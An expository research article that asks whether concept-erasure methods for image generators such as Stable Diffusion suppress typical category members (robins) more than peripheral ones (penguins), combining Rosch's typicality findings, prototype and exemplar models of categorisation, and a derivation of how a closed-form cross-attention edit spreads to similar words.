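# Do concept removal methods erase category prototypes while leaving peripheral members intact?

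## Graded categories and how concepts are removed from generative models

Concept removal, also called concept erasure or unlearning, means changing a trained generative model, or the way people run it, so that it stops producing a chosen thing. That thing may be an object, a kind of content such as nudity or violence, an artist's style, or a named person. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion.

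Suppose an engineer uses a removal method to erase "bird" from an image model, and the prompt "a photo of a bird" then produces a bush or an empty sky. The model may well still produce birds for some other prompts, such as "a robin", "a penguin", "a feathered animal on a branch" or "a red bird". Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people consider some members of a category better examples than others, and that they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. If removal follows the same ordering, it will erase the robin and leave the penguin, and an engineer who tests only with robins will wrongly conclude that the model can no longer produce birds.

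### Good birds and poor birds

The standard evidence for graded categories comes from Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. A Russian psychology site reposts part of her 1975 paper, in English, under the heading Рош, *Когнитивные представления семантических категорий* ("Cognitive representations of semantic categories"). Rosch argued against the old assumption that a category is defined by a list of conditions and that everything meeting all of them is equally a member.

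Rosch chose ten categories of common concrete things and had 209 students rate members of each: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. On her 7-point scale, 1 meant a very good example and 7 a very poor one (or no member at all). Her instructions described a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as a less doggy one, and told the students that liking a thing had nothing to do with how good an example it was. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, count 565 rated items in her list, including 54 birds, with robins and canaries near the top and penguins and emus well below.

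The students agreed with each other surprisingly closely. When Rosch split them at random into halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Psychologists call this goodness of example typicality. In experiments from 1973 that Misra and colleagues describe, people confirmed sentences like "a robin is a bird" faster when the category member was typical.

In another experiment, Rosch showed people the name of a colour category shortly before a pair of colours and asked whether the two colours matched. The name sped up responses to good examples of the category and slowed responses to poor ones. She then found a very similar effect with everyday categories like furniture. A category's name therefore seems to bring to mind something closer to its best members than to its worst. This finding bears more directly on removal because engineers usually tell a removal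 method what to remove by giving it a name.

*Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) reports numerical ratings from a later survey on the same scale, in which 50 students rated each category.

| Category | Among the best examples | In between | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | dove 2.04, robin 2.16 | owl 3.40 | chicken 4.32, vulture 4.74 |
| Fruit | orange 1.14, apple 1.18 | watermelon 3.12 | avocado 5.28, tomato 5.28 |
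| Vehicle | car 1.12, truck 1.78 | airplane 3.26 | tank 4.96, skates 5.90 |
| Furniture | chair 1.24, table 1.26 | piano 3.98 | radio 5.30, picture 5.32 |
| Weapon | gun 1.40, rifle 1.44 | fists 4.06 | hammer 5.86, automobile 6.18 |

Birds have the least reliable ratings of the five categories. The two surveys' ratings correlate at only 0.71 for birds, compared with 0.93 for fruit, probably partly because Uyeda and Mandler used the 30 birds that people name most often, which leaves out penguins and ostriches and narrows the range of ratings. Researchers testing concept removal on birds can rely on the difference in ratings between a robin and a penguin, but not much on the difference between a crow and a parrot.

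Typicality rankings also vary between groups of people. *Prototype frames* (Schuster, 2022) compares fourteen sets of ratings, each rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In a study from South Florida, the mammee, a tropical fruit, scored 0.04 among English speakers and 0.81 among Spanish speakers. There is no single human typicality gradient for a model to match, though the surveys agree well enough on most common items to be usable.

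### Where the gradient comes from

People tend to consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that the best members of a category are those that share the most features with the other members. They borrowed the idea from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that things called by the same word need not all share a single feature, and may only have overlapping similarities, as relatives do.

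To test it, they took 20 members from each of six categories and had 400 students write down whatever attributes came to mind for an item in a minute and a half. Each attribute then received a weight equal to the number of members, out of 20, that have it. If fourteen of the twenty vehicles have wheels, "has wheels" adds 14 to the score of each of those fourteen. An item's family resemblance is the sum of its weights:

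$$F(x)=\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{attributes of }x} n_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of members with attribute $a$. Ranking the items by this score came close to ranking them by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. For fruit the counts were 16 and 0. Typical members also belonged less strongly to other categories. A correlation can't show that shared features *cause* typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories out of letter strings, where they could control the overlap themselves, and there too people learned the items with more family resemblance more easily and rated them as better examples.

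One further result gives the best reason to suspect that removal might follow typicality. Rosch and Mervis had people judge how similar the members of five of the categories were to one another, with the category name included as an extra item, and then placed all the items in a space where similar things lie close together. The name landed in the middle, next to the best examples, while the poor examples lay further out. If a model arranges its words in a similar way, then an edit aimed at the word "bird" lands among the robins and sparrows, a long way from the penguins. (Psychologists disagree about what people store, whether an average "prototype" or many remembered cases, and the two views lead to somewhat different expectations about removal.)

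### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion belongs to a class called diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a picture, or rather to a compressed version of it, and train a network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. In symbols, with $z_t$ for the picture at noise level $t$, $c$ for the caption, $\epsilon$ for the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate, training minimises

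$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c)\rVert^2 .$$

Generation runs the process in reverse, which is called denoising. It starts from pure noise, and the network repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it, typically for a few dozen steps, until a picture is left.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers called a vector. It processes the words together, so the vector for "branch" in "a bird on a branch" also contains some information about the bird. The denoising network uses these vectors in its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, one matrix converts every word vector into a "key" and another converts it into a "value". The layer compares each region of the picture with the keys and gives that region a weighted mix of the values, with more weight on the words whose keys match it best. Everything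 the word "bird" contributes to the picture passes through these two kinds of matrix, so they are an obvious place to intervene.

The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, a trick for making pictures follow their prompts more closely. At every step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr]$$

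The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and $s$, usually well above 1, scales that shift. Several removal methods effectively reverse the shift.

### Ways of removing a concept

**Fine-tuning the output.** The best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), continues training the model until the erased prompt no longer produces its usual result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the general objective for such methods as

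$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid \tilde c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_r)\rVert^2 ,$$

leaving out the averaging. Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $c_e$ the erased prompt, $\tilde c$ a stand-in such as "a photo", and $c_r$ a prompt for something worth keeping. The left-hand term makes the new model treat "bird" as the old one treated the stand-in, and the other term holds everything else in place. ESD-style erasure replaces the stand-in with a computed target, $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)]$, which is the guidance formula with its sign flipped, so that the word "bird" now pushes the picture *away* from birds. One variant, ESD-x, retrains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u retrains weights in the denoising network more broadly.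 In either case the engineer's description of the concept is a word or a short phrase.

**Closed-form edits.** Other methods skip training and compute new cross-attention matrices directly. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for a matrix $W$ that sends the vector for "bird", $v_e$, to wherever the old matrix $W_0$ sent some replacement $v_*$, while leaving a list of preserved words where they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the solution shows how far the edit spreads. For any other word vector $v$, the output changes by

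$$(W-W_0)\,v = W_0\,(v_*-v_e)\,\cdot\,\bigl(v_e^{\top}C^{-1}v\bigr),$$

where $C$ sums up the erased and preserved vectors. The final factor is a single number, a kind of similarity between $v$ and "bird". So the edit reaches "robin" and "penguin" too, each in proportion to how much it resembles "bird" by this measure, unless the engineer has put them on the preserved list.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes RECE as repeating this kind of edit, searching after each round for vectors that still regenerate the concept and removing those too. MACE, which was designed to erase many concepts at once, edits the matrices so that the *other* words in a prompt stop carrying traces of the erased concept. It then trains a small add-on for each concept and merges the add-ons. UCE and RECE start from the concept's name, while MACE also uses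 pictures the model generated from that name.

Even after a concept has been successfully erased, an attacker can often find an odd string of text that brings it back. AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training to prevent this. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method searches for a prompt $c^*$, close to the erased one, that makes the edited model behave most like the original model given "bird". It then trains against $c^*$ instead of the plain word, and repeats the search as the model changes. The engineer supplies only the word "bird", not a list of birds. How far the training extends beyond that word, and whether it reaches penguins, depends on which nearby prompts the search finds useful.

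The removal method that takes the least effort is guidance at run time, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each denoising step, the software estimates how the unwanted concept would change the image and subtracts that from the change the user's prompt would make. Negative prompts, which many image tools offer, are a simple form of this, and Safe Latent Diffusion does it with a fixed list of unsafe terms. The subtraction applies to every prompt, so using "bird" as the negative prompt also pushes a request for a penguin away from birds. How much this matters depends on how far the model's idea of a bird overlaps with the penguin being generated. ESD computes a similar push but trains the model to apply it only to the erased prompt, so any effect on "penguin" is a side effect of shared weights.

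None of these methods is given a definition of a bird, a list of species, or typicality ratings. Li and colleagues make this point about nudity, noting that most methods erase one word although users may equally well write "naked" or "sexual". If removal follows a typicality gradient, the gradient must come from how the model already organizes words and images.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit can remove a concept such as "bird". In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still generate birds, but the edit steers the prompt away from them. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of birds themselves unlikely. They place ESD and UCE nearer to avoidance, and methods such as gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, nearer to destruction. The purest form of avoidance, an edit that affected only the word "bird", would leave the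 robin and the penguin equally intact, since each has its own name. A typicality gradient can appear only if the edit spreads beyond the word and affects some birds more than others. A very narrow or very thorough edit would produce no gradient, so the hypothesis could fail in either case.

### Three meanings of "peripheral"

The methods mostly work on the erased prompt itself. Lu and colleagues tested seven of them on ten objects and three art styles, and an image classifier detected the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures on average. The methods work less well on other prompts, which researchers can vary from the erased one in at least three ways.

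- An unusual *member* is a true but poor example of the category, like the penguin.
- An unusual *wording* describes the thing without its usual name, like "a feathered animal on a branch".
- An unusual *combination* adds attributes or other objects to the name, like "a red bird" or, for the category of cars, "a small red wooden car".

It's tempting to treat these as one scale running from central to odd, but they come apart easily:

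| Prompt, after erasing "bird" | Member | Wording | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| a robin | typical | ordinary name, without "bird" | plain |
| a penguin | atypical | ordinary name, without "bird" | plain |
| a small songbird-like animal with an orange breast | typical | description | plain |
| a bird riding a bicycle | unspecified | the erased word itself | unusual |
| a flightless black-and-white swimmer with a beak, in a hat | atypical | description | unusual |

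Typicality ratings rank the members of a category, not the prompts that describe them. A robin is a highly typical bird whether a prompt names it or describes it. If a description still produces a robin after erasure but the word "robin" does not, the difference is due to the prompt's wording rather than the robin's typicality.

Combinations are harder, because typicality doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. Schuster discusses the standard example that a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Similarly, "red" and "bird" may each be ordinary, while "red bird" describes something that the word "bird" alone seldom produces. Image models also make more mistakes on prompts with several parts, even when no concept has been removed, so a bird missing from a complicated scene may not be a result of the removal.

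A poor example is also different from a doubtful member. Penguins and robins are both clearly birds, as Schuster notes, whereas people rate dolphins as somewhat typical of fish even though they are clearly not fish. After someone erases "bird" from a model, it should therefore no longer generate penguins, but it should still generate bats, which only resemble birds.

### Measuring what is left

Counting the birds that still appear after removal can mislead, because models don't produce every kind of bird equally well to begin with. The residual rate corrects for this by dividing how often the concept appears after removal by how often it appeared before, for the same prompt:

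$$R=\frac{\text{share of images with a bird after removal}}{\text{share of images with a bird before removal}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone makes 100 pictures for each prompt before erasing "bird" and 100 more afterwards.

| Prompt | Birds before | Birds after | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a robin | 96 | 24 | 0.25 |
| a penguin | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |
| a bird riding a bicycle | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

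The robin and the penguin leaked equally by raw count, but the residual rates show that removal eliminated 75% of the robins and only 60% of the penguins, as the typicality hypothesis predicts. The bicycle prompt has the highest residual rate, but that rate is the least reliable, since two pictures more or fewer would move it to 0.75 or 0.25.

The ratio also changes little when the image classifier that does the counting misses some birds. If it misses a third of all penguins, it misses about a third both before and after removal, so the ratio hardly changes. False alarms distort the ratio more. If the classifier reports birds in 5% of birdless pictures, the count after removal will stay near 5% even when no birds remain. This raises the ratio most for prompts that produced few birds in the first place. Those tend to be the unusual ones, so false alarms alone can produce a typicality gradient.

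## What prototype and exemplar models predict about removal

A typicality gradient in the residual rates would be more convincing if a theory had predicted its direction and starting point in advance. Two families of psychological models can make such predictions. Both calculate how strongly an item belongs to a category from its similarity to something in memory, either a single average (prototype models) or many separate cases (exemplar models).

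Prototype and exemplar models can describe removal, though nobody designed them to, if we assume that an edit suppresses each thing in proportion to its similarity to whatever the engineer erased. For at least one published method, this assumption is close to a mathematical fact about the edit.

### One average or many instances

Both models place items in a space where similar things lie close together, so that each item $x$ has coordinates and any two items have a distance $d$. Similarity then fades with distance:

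$$s(x,y)=e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

The constant $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. At $c=2$, items one unit apart have a similarity of 0.14, and items two units apart have a similarity of 0.02.

In the prototype model, a person who has seen the members $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of a category averages their coordinates into a single point $m$, the prototype, and judges a new item by its similarity to that point. In the exemplar model the person keeps all the members and adds up the new item's similarity to each of them:

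$$S_{\text{prototype}}(x)=e^{-c\,d(x,m)},\qquad S_{\text{exemplar}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}$$

The exemplar model goes back to Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. They proposed that a new item acts as a retrieval cue that brings back similar stored cases and their categories. In their version, each difference between two items multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but a single difference (it isn't alive) can reduce the similarity to almost nothing. If people simply added up points of resemblance, it would be harder to explain why nobody mistakes a mannequin for a person.

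The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to features that vary continuously. The exponential formula keeps the multiplication rule if distances along separate features add, since $e^{-c(d_1+d_2)}=e^{-cd_1}\times e^{-cd_2}$. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, proposed that people judge an item's typicality by $S_{\text{exemplar}}$, its summed similarity to the category's own members, and decide which category it belongs to by dividing that sum by its summed similarity to the members of every category.

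People can judge one item a better example of a category than another, yet be less likely to sort it into that category. In one experiment that Nosofsky reanalysed, people learned a rule for sorting geometric figures, and the experimenter made one kind of figure a member of the category only some of the time. When it was a member on three quarters of its appearances, people picked it as the better example 71% of the time over figures that were always members, even though they were less likely to sort it into the category. The same distinction applies to removal methods, which might suppress things that are similar to "bird" or things that are more similar to "bird" than to anything else.

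Prototype and exemplar models usually make the same predictions, because an item near the average usually has many members close to it. Psychologists tell the models apart using items that are equally far from the average but have different neighbours. Medin and Schaffer taught people two categories of three figures each. The figures varied in form, size, colour and position, each with two possible values, written here as 0 and 1.

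| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 0000 |
| 1010 | 0100 |
| 0101 | 1011 |

Each feature is most often 1 in category A and 0 in category B, so the prototypes are 1111 and 0000. A prototype model predicts that they are equally easy to learn. But 0000 differs by one feature from 0100, which is also in B, while 1111 differs by one feature from 1011, which is in B rather than A. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, a value Medin and Schaffer use in an illustration, the exemplar model predicts 88% correct answers for 0000 and 78% for 1111. The exemplar model consistently explained the data better in four experiments that tested differences of this kind with geometric forms and schematic faces.

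Prototype effects can also appear when nobody stores a prototype. In another study that Nosofsky reanalysed, people sorted descriptions of imaginary people into two clubs. Afterwards they were most confident about the club membership of the two prototypes, which they had never seen. When asked which descriptions they *had* seen, they were most confident about ones that had come up often in training. Other psychologists concluded from the results that people learn both the individual cases and the category's more abstract characteristics. Nosofsky reproduced both confidence orderings using a model with only stored cases and one adjustable number, the distance added by each mismatching feature. The best-fitting value was 2.12, so $c=2$ is reasonable for a worked example, although his fits to other data gave values from 0.7 to 2.9.

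Other psychologists objected that the experiments favouring exemplars used overlapping categories of about four items each, which people can memorise, and that people may change strategy as they learn. In John Anderson's rational model, which falls between the prototype and exemplar models, people store several clusters per category, each with its own centre. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* gives a formal proof that Medin and Schaffer's model is the special case in which every cluster holds a single exemplar. The rational model may be the most useful one for thinking about removal, since a category like "vehicle" plausibly has one cluster of cars, one of boats and one of aircraft.

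### From similarity to suppression

Suppose an engineer erases "robin" from an image model, and the edit suppresses every other animal in proportion to its similarity to a robin. This example uses $c=2$ and invented distances. An ostrich lies 1.2 from a robin, so the edit barely suppresses it, with a strength of $e^{-2.4}=0.09$. A seal lies 1.3 away, so the strength is 0.07.

If the engineer also erases "penguin", suppression of the ostrich, which is 0.4 from a penguin, rises by $e^{-0.8}=0.45$ to 0.54. But suppression of the seal also rises, from 0.07 to 0.44, even though seals are not birds. Like penguins, seals are sleek swimming animals found on cold coasts, and this one lies 0.5 from a penguin.

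The table also includes a third option, in which the engineer averages the robin and the penguin into one point and erases it. The table's values are straight-line distances, based on the assumption that the robin and the penguin are 1.0 apart.

| Animal | "Robin" erased | "Robin" and "penguin" erased separately | Their average erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| Penguin | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
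| Ostrich | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Seal | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

A total above 1 means full suppression. Averaging works poorly here because the midpoint between a robin and a penguin isn't close to either. A single well-placed erasure can cover most of "bird" if the model represents it as one compact region, as in prototype theory. If the model instead represents "bird" as scattered separate cases, as in exemplar theory, the engineer has to erase them one by one, and their average may not be close to any of them.

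None of the three options separates birds from seals better than the others. The ostrich's suppression is about 1.2 times the seal's in every column, because the calculation ignores whether an animal is a bird and the seal is only slightly further than the ostrich from everything the engineer erased.

### The same gradient in a published edit

All of this rests on the assumption that suppression follows similarity. For Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the closed-form method that rewrites the cross-attention matrices, one can check the assumption, because the edit has an exact solution. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced the method. In the notation used earlier, $W_0$ is the old matrix, $W$ the new one, $v_e$ the vector for the erased word, $v_*$ the vector for its replacement, and $v_1,v_2,\dots$ the vectors of words to preserve.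 With one erased word, the edit minimises

$$\lVert Wv_e-W_0v_*\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wv_j-W_0v_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms are the replacement and preservation goals described earlier. The last one, called a ridge term, penalises any change to the matrix, with a strength $\lambda$ that the engineer chooses. Gandikota and colleagues don't include it in their main objective, but the method needs something like it because solving the problem means inverting a matrix, which is impossible if there are fewer preserved words than dimensions in a word vector. The supplement to *Unified Concept Editing* (Gandikota, 2024) adds an artificial preserved vector along every coordinate axis, which amounts to a ridge term. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also includes a term that guarantees the inverse exists.

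To see what the edit does to other words, write $\Delta=W-W_0$ for the change in the matrix and $r=W_0v_*-W_0v_e$ for the full shift from the erased word's old output to the replacement's. Then collect everything that resists change into one matrix, $P=\sum_j v_jv_j^{\top}+\lambda I$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\Delta\,\bigl(v_ev_e^{\top}+P\bigr)=r\,v_e^{\top}.$$

The matrix in brackets is the one earlier called $C$. Multiplying by its inverse gives $\Delta$. A standard identity for inverses of this kind (the Sherman–Morrison formula) then separates the erased word from the preserved ones, and for any word vector $v$ the output moves by

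$$(W-W_0)\,v\;=\;r\cdot\frac{v_e^{\top}P^{-1}v}{1+v_e^{\top}P^{-1}v_e}.$$

Subtracting $W_0$ from Gandikota and colleagues' published solution and rearranging gives the same expression. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) already published the one-word shift, written with the combined matrix, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. The rearrangement in terms of $P$ and the worked numbers that follow are not theirs.

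Every word moves in the same direction, $r$, but by a different amount. The fraction is the suppression gradient. Its numerator is a kind of similarity between the word and "bird", and its denominator is the same for all words.

The simplest case has no preserved words and a ridge of 0.1, so $P=0.1I$. If all word vectors have length 1, the similarity reduces to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

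| Word's cosine with "bird" | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|
| 1.0 ("bird" itself) | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 |

This case resembles actual practice. When Gandikota and colleagues erased objects such as French horns and garbage trucks, they didn't list any words to preserve, so only the ridge limited the edit. Raising the ridge from 0.1 to 1 would cut every number in the table by 45% but leave their proportions unchanged, so this setting controls the strength of the edit but not how its effect is distributed among words.

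The vector for "penguin" has a part that points along "bird" and a remainder at right angles to it. At a share of 0.36, the edit swaps 91% of the first part for the replacement and leaves the remainder alone. It does the same to "robin". The edit therefore removes the same *proportion* of whatever each word shares with "bird", and penguins survive better only because "penguin" shares less with "bird" to begin with. If the remainder is enough for the model to draw a penguin, it will still draw penguins after the edit.

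Preserved words bend the gradient. Suppose the engineer wants to keep bats and puts "bat" on the preserved list. The cosines here are invented.

| Word | Cosine with "bird" | Cosine with "bat" | Share with no preserved words | Share with "bat" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| robin | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| owl | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| bat | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

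Putting "bat" on the list of preserved concepts protects bats almost completely and barely weakens the removal of "bird" itself. It does weaken the removal of owls, which resemble bats about as much as they resemble the word "bird". The preserved concepts work roughly like rival categories in Nosofsky's classification rule, where similarity to a rival counts against membership. An engineer who preserves non-members close to the category can therefore expect some of the members most similar to them to be incompletely removed.

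When two words are erased, the edit solves for both at once, so it doesn't count their overlap twice as a plain sum of similarities would. Suppose "robin" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0.3, and "ostrich" has a cosine of 0.4 with "robin" and 0.8 with "penguin". Two separate single-word edits would give "ostrich" 0.36 of the shift for "robin" and 0.73 of the shift for "penguin". The joint edit gives it 0.18 and 0.68. This still suppresses "ostrich" far more than erasing "robin" alone would, and it would do the same to "seal" if its cosines were similar.

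The same coefficient appears in a closely related formula that engineers use to change single facts in language models. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculated it for pairs of subjects in several models. It was near 0 for most pairs, so an edit to one subject would hardly affect the other. But in the first layer of four models, the coefficient for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. Hu and colleagues report that editing such a model to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it give French as Bukovsky's. In one of the models, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a coefficient of 1.00, although they come from rival companies. The coefficient therefore identifies other subjects that an edit will affect, but it measures similarity within the model, which need not match what a person would recognise as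 typicality. The overlaps were smaller in larger models, which suggests that edits to them may spread less.

### Where the formula stops being reliable

The derivation is exact for one step, multiplying a word vector by an edited matrix, and holds wherever that step is linear. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) likewise describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

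The derivation is therefore not specific to Stable Diffusion. But several things that happen before and after that step limit how literally one can take the numbers.

Similarity in the formula is linear in the cosine, while in the psychological models it decays exponentially with distance. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, and two with a cosine of 0.4 are 1.10 apart. At $c=2$ the exponential rule would give them similarities of 0.28 and 0.11, against 0.8 and 0.4 on the linear rule. A UCE edit should therefore spread further from the erased word than the robin example suggests. A cosine can also be negative, unlike similarity in the psychological models, and the edit then pushes the word's output the opposite way.

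Word vectors also vary with the prompt. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "branch" in "a bird on a branch" contains some information about the bird, and the edit changes that vector much less than the vector for "bird". *MACE* (2024) points out that this remaining information can be enough to bring the unwanted concept back. A word's vector also depends on its position in the prompt. For a phrase of several words, Gandikota and colleagues align the edit on the last word.

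Zhang and colleagues roughly measured how much this matters. They altered the edit so that the shift at every preserved word is exactly zero, then erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier's accuracy on the other nine still fell by 2.4 points on average, although the formula alone predicts no loss. With UCE, it fell by 6.7 points. They attribute the remaining loss to word position and the mixing between words. When they edited a newer model, FLUX, at an earlier layer where no mixing has happened yet, the loss was only 0.6 points. This fits their explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

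A bigger problem is that pictures don't change in proportion to the text vectors. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of random noise to an unedited model's text vectors for "a photo of Church" and counted how often a classifier's top label for the resulting picture was still "church".

| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
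| Churches recognised | 86% | 80% | 75% | 38% | 1% |

The church survives a fair amount of disturbance and then vanishes over a fairly narrow range. The exact thresholds won't carry over to an edit, because an edit pushes towards a replacement while this noise is random. But if edits behave at all like this, a smooth gradient of 0.91, 0.73 and 0.36 in the vectors could leave no birds, no robins and nearly all of the penguins in the pictures. Predicting the ranking of the words is therefore safer than predicting the size of the gaps between them.

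The threshold may also help explain lopsided damage, which the formula doesn't predict for vectors of equal length and $P=\lambda I$. The coefficient is then symmetric, so erasing "robin" should hurt penguins as much as erasing "penguin" hurts robins. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of erasure on 25 concepts and found that the damage was often lopsided. Unequal vector lengths could produce some of this, and so could one concept being closer than the other to the threshold where its pictures degrade sharply.

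Finally, the formula covers only closed-form edits. ESD and the other fine-tuning methods have no exact solution to inspect. Like closed-form edits, they change shared weights in response to one prompt, so their effects probably spread in a broadly similar way, but this is only an analogy.

### The gradient starts at the erased prompt

In the formula, $v_e$ is the vector for whatever text the engineer typed, and no term represents the category's best example. The gradient therefore runs outward from that text, and it matches the typicality gradient only if the text lies near the typical members.

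Erasing "bird" would plausibly damage typical birds most, because people's similarity judgments put a category's name close to its best examples, and a model trained on human captions may do the same. Other erasures clearly don't follow typicality. Erasing "English springer", a spaniel breed that is a standard target in erasure benchmarks, should do most damage to other spaniels, then to dogs in general, regardless of how typical people consider spaniels to be. Likewise, erasing "penguin" should damage ostriches more than robins, even though robins are more typical birds.

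The prediction is less obvious for superordinate categories such as "vehicle". People rate a car as nearly the best example of a vehicle, but they seldom use the rather official word "vehicle" to describe a picture of one. The vector for "vehicle" might therefore lie some way from "car", perhaps closer to "military vehicle" or "vehicle registration", and erasing it could leave the model able to generate even the most typical vehicles. If a benchmark found that many cars still appeared after "vehicle" was erased, that would count against the simple typicality hypothesis, but it would be compatible with erasure that weakens with distance from the erased prompt.

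The choice of replacement determines the size and direction of the full shift $r$, but it doesn't change each word's share of that shift. For example, $r$ is smaller if the engineer turns "English springer" into "dog" than into "sky". Researchers can therefore change how much total damage an edit does without changing which words it damages most.

### Four predictions

Together, the psychological models and the derivation support four predictions. They concern residual rates, not raw counts.

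1. **Leakage grows with distance from the erased prompt.** After an engineer erases "bird", penguins should leak more than robins if "penguin" lies further from "bird" in the original model. Researchers have to measure that distance before the edit, because otherwise they could call anything that leaked "distant" and the prediction could never fail. It would fail if leakage were unrelated to distance, or if close relatives leaked most. The latter could happen if common items resist removal because the model has seen so many of them. Unusual combinations fall outside this prediction unless someone measures the whole phrase, since, as the pet fish shows, one can't read the position of a combination off its parts.

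2. **Near non-members suffer as much as equally distant members.** Neither the exponential formula nor the linear one contains a term for membership. If "bat" and "ostrich" are equally far from "bird", an edit with no preserved words should damage both equally. This separates distance from typicality more cleanly than the first prediction does, since a bat isn't a bird of any kind, typical or otherwise. The fair test compares members and non-members at matched distances. If members lose more, the model has some representation of birdhood beyond plain similarity to the word, and the edit has found it. A preserved list complicates matters, because it protects the non-members on it and, to a lesser extent, the members nearby.

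3. **Erasing more instances widens coverage and collateral loss together.** Adding "penguin" to "robin" catches the ostrich and also the seal. The price depends on where the new instance lies. Adding "sparrow" to "robin" would gain little and cost little, while an instance at the edge of the category brings in new members and new outsiders at once. Gandikota and colleagues saw losses mount when they erased artists' styles in bulk. With 100 artists erased, pictures for ordinary captions matched their text almost as well as before, scoring 30.1 on an automatic measure against 31.3 for the original model. With 500 erased the score was 21.1, and with 1,000 it was 16.8. They drew the erased and preserved artists from the same pool of 1,000, however, so the protected list shrank as the erased list grew, and the two effects are hard to separate.

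4. **A category with several centres leaks at the centres not named.** If "vehicle" consists of a cluster of cars, a cluster of boats and a cluster of aircraft, an edit that lands among the cars should miss the boats. It should miss *all* the boats, including perfectly ordinary ones that anybody would call good examples of a boat. A model of the category with a single prototype predicts a smooth decline from the middle to the edge, whereas a model with several clusters predicts patches, with some whole families of members gone and others almost untouched. Typicality ratings for the category as a whole would then be a poor guide to what survives, and an engineer would do better to test one ordinary member from each family than a long list of increasingly odd ones.

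## Whether models share the human typicality gradient

The predictions concern distances inside a model, which researchers have to measure separately for each model. Human typicality ratings are much easier to look up, but they can stand in for these distances only if "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is in the model, and if most other members also follow the human ordering.

Studies of this question usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and people put the members in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.4 means that the model and people agree about which of two random members is the better example 64% of the time. At 0.2 they agree 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

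### Word vectors

In an early test from 2021, Misra and colleagues gave language models the start of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and recorded the probability of the category name, like "bird", as the next word. Across Rosch's 565 items, these probabilities correlated with her typicality ratings at 0.24 to 0.41. Some of this correlation probably reflects which words tend to follow each other, since a simple model that only counts runs of up to five words in Wikipedia did almost as well as some of the small neural networks.

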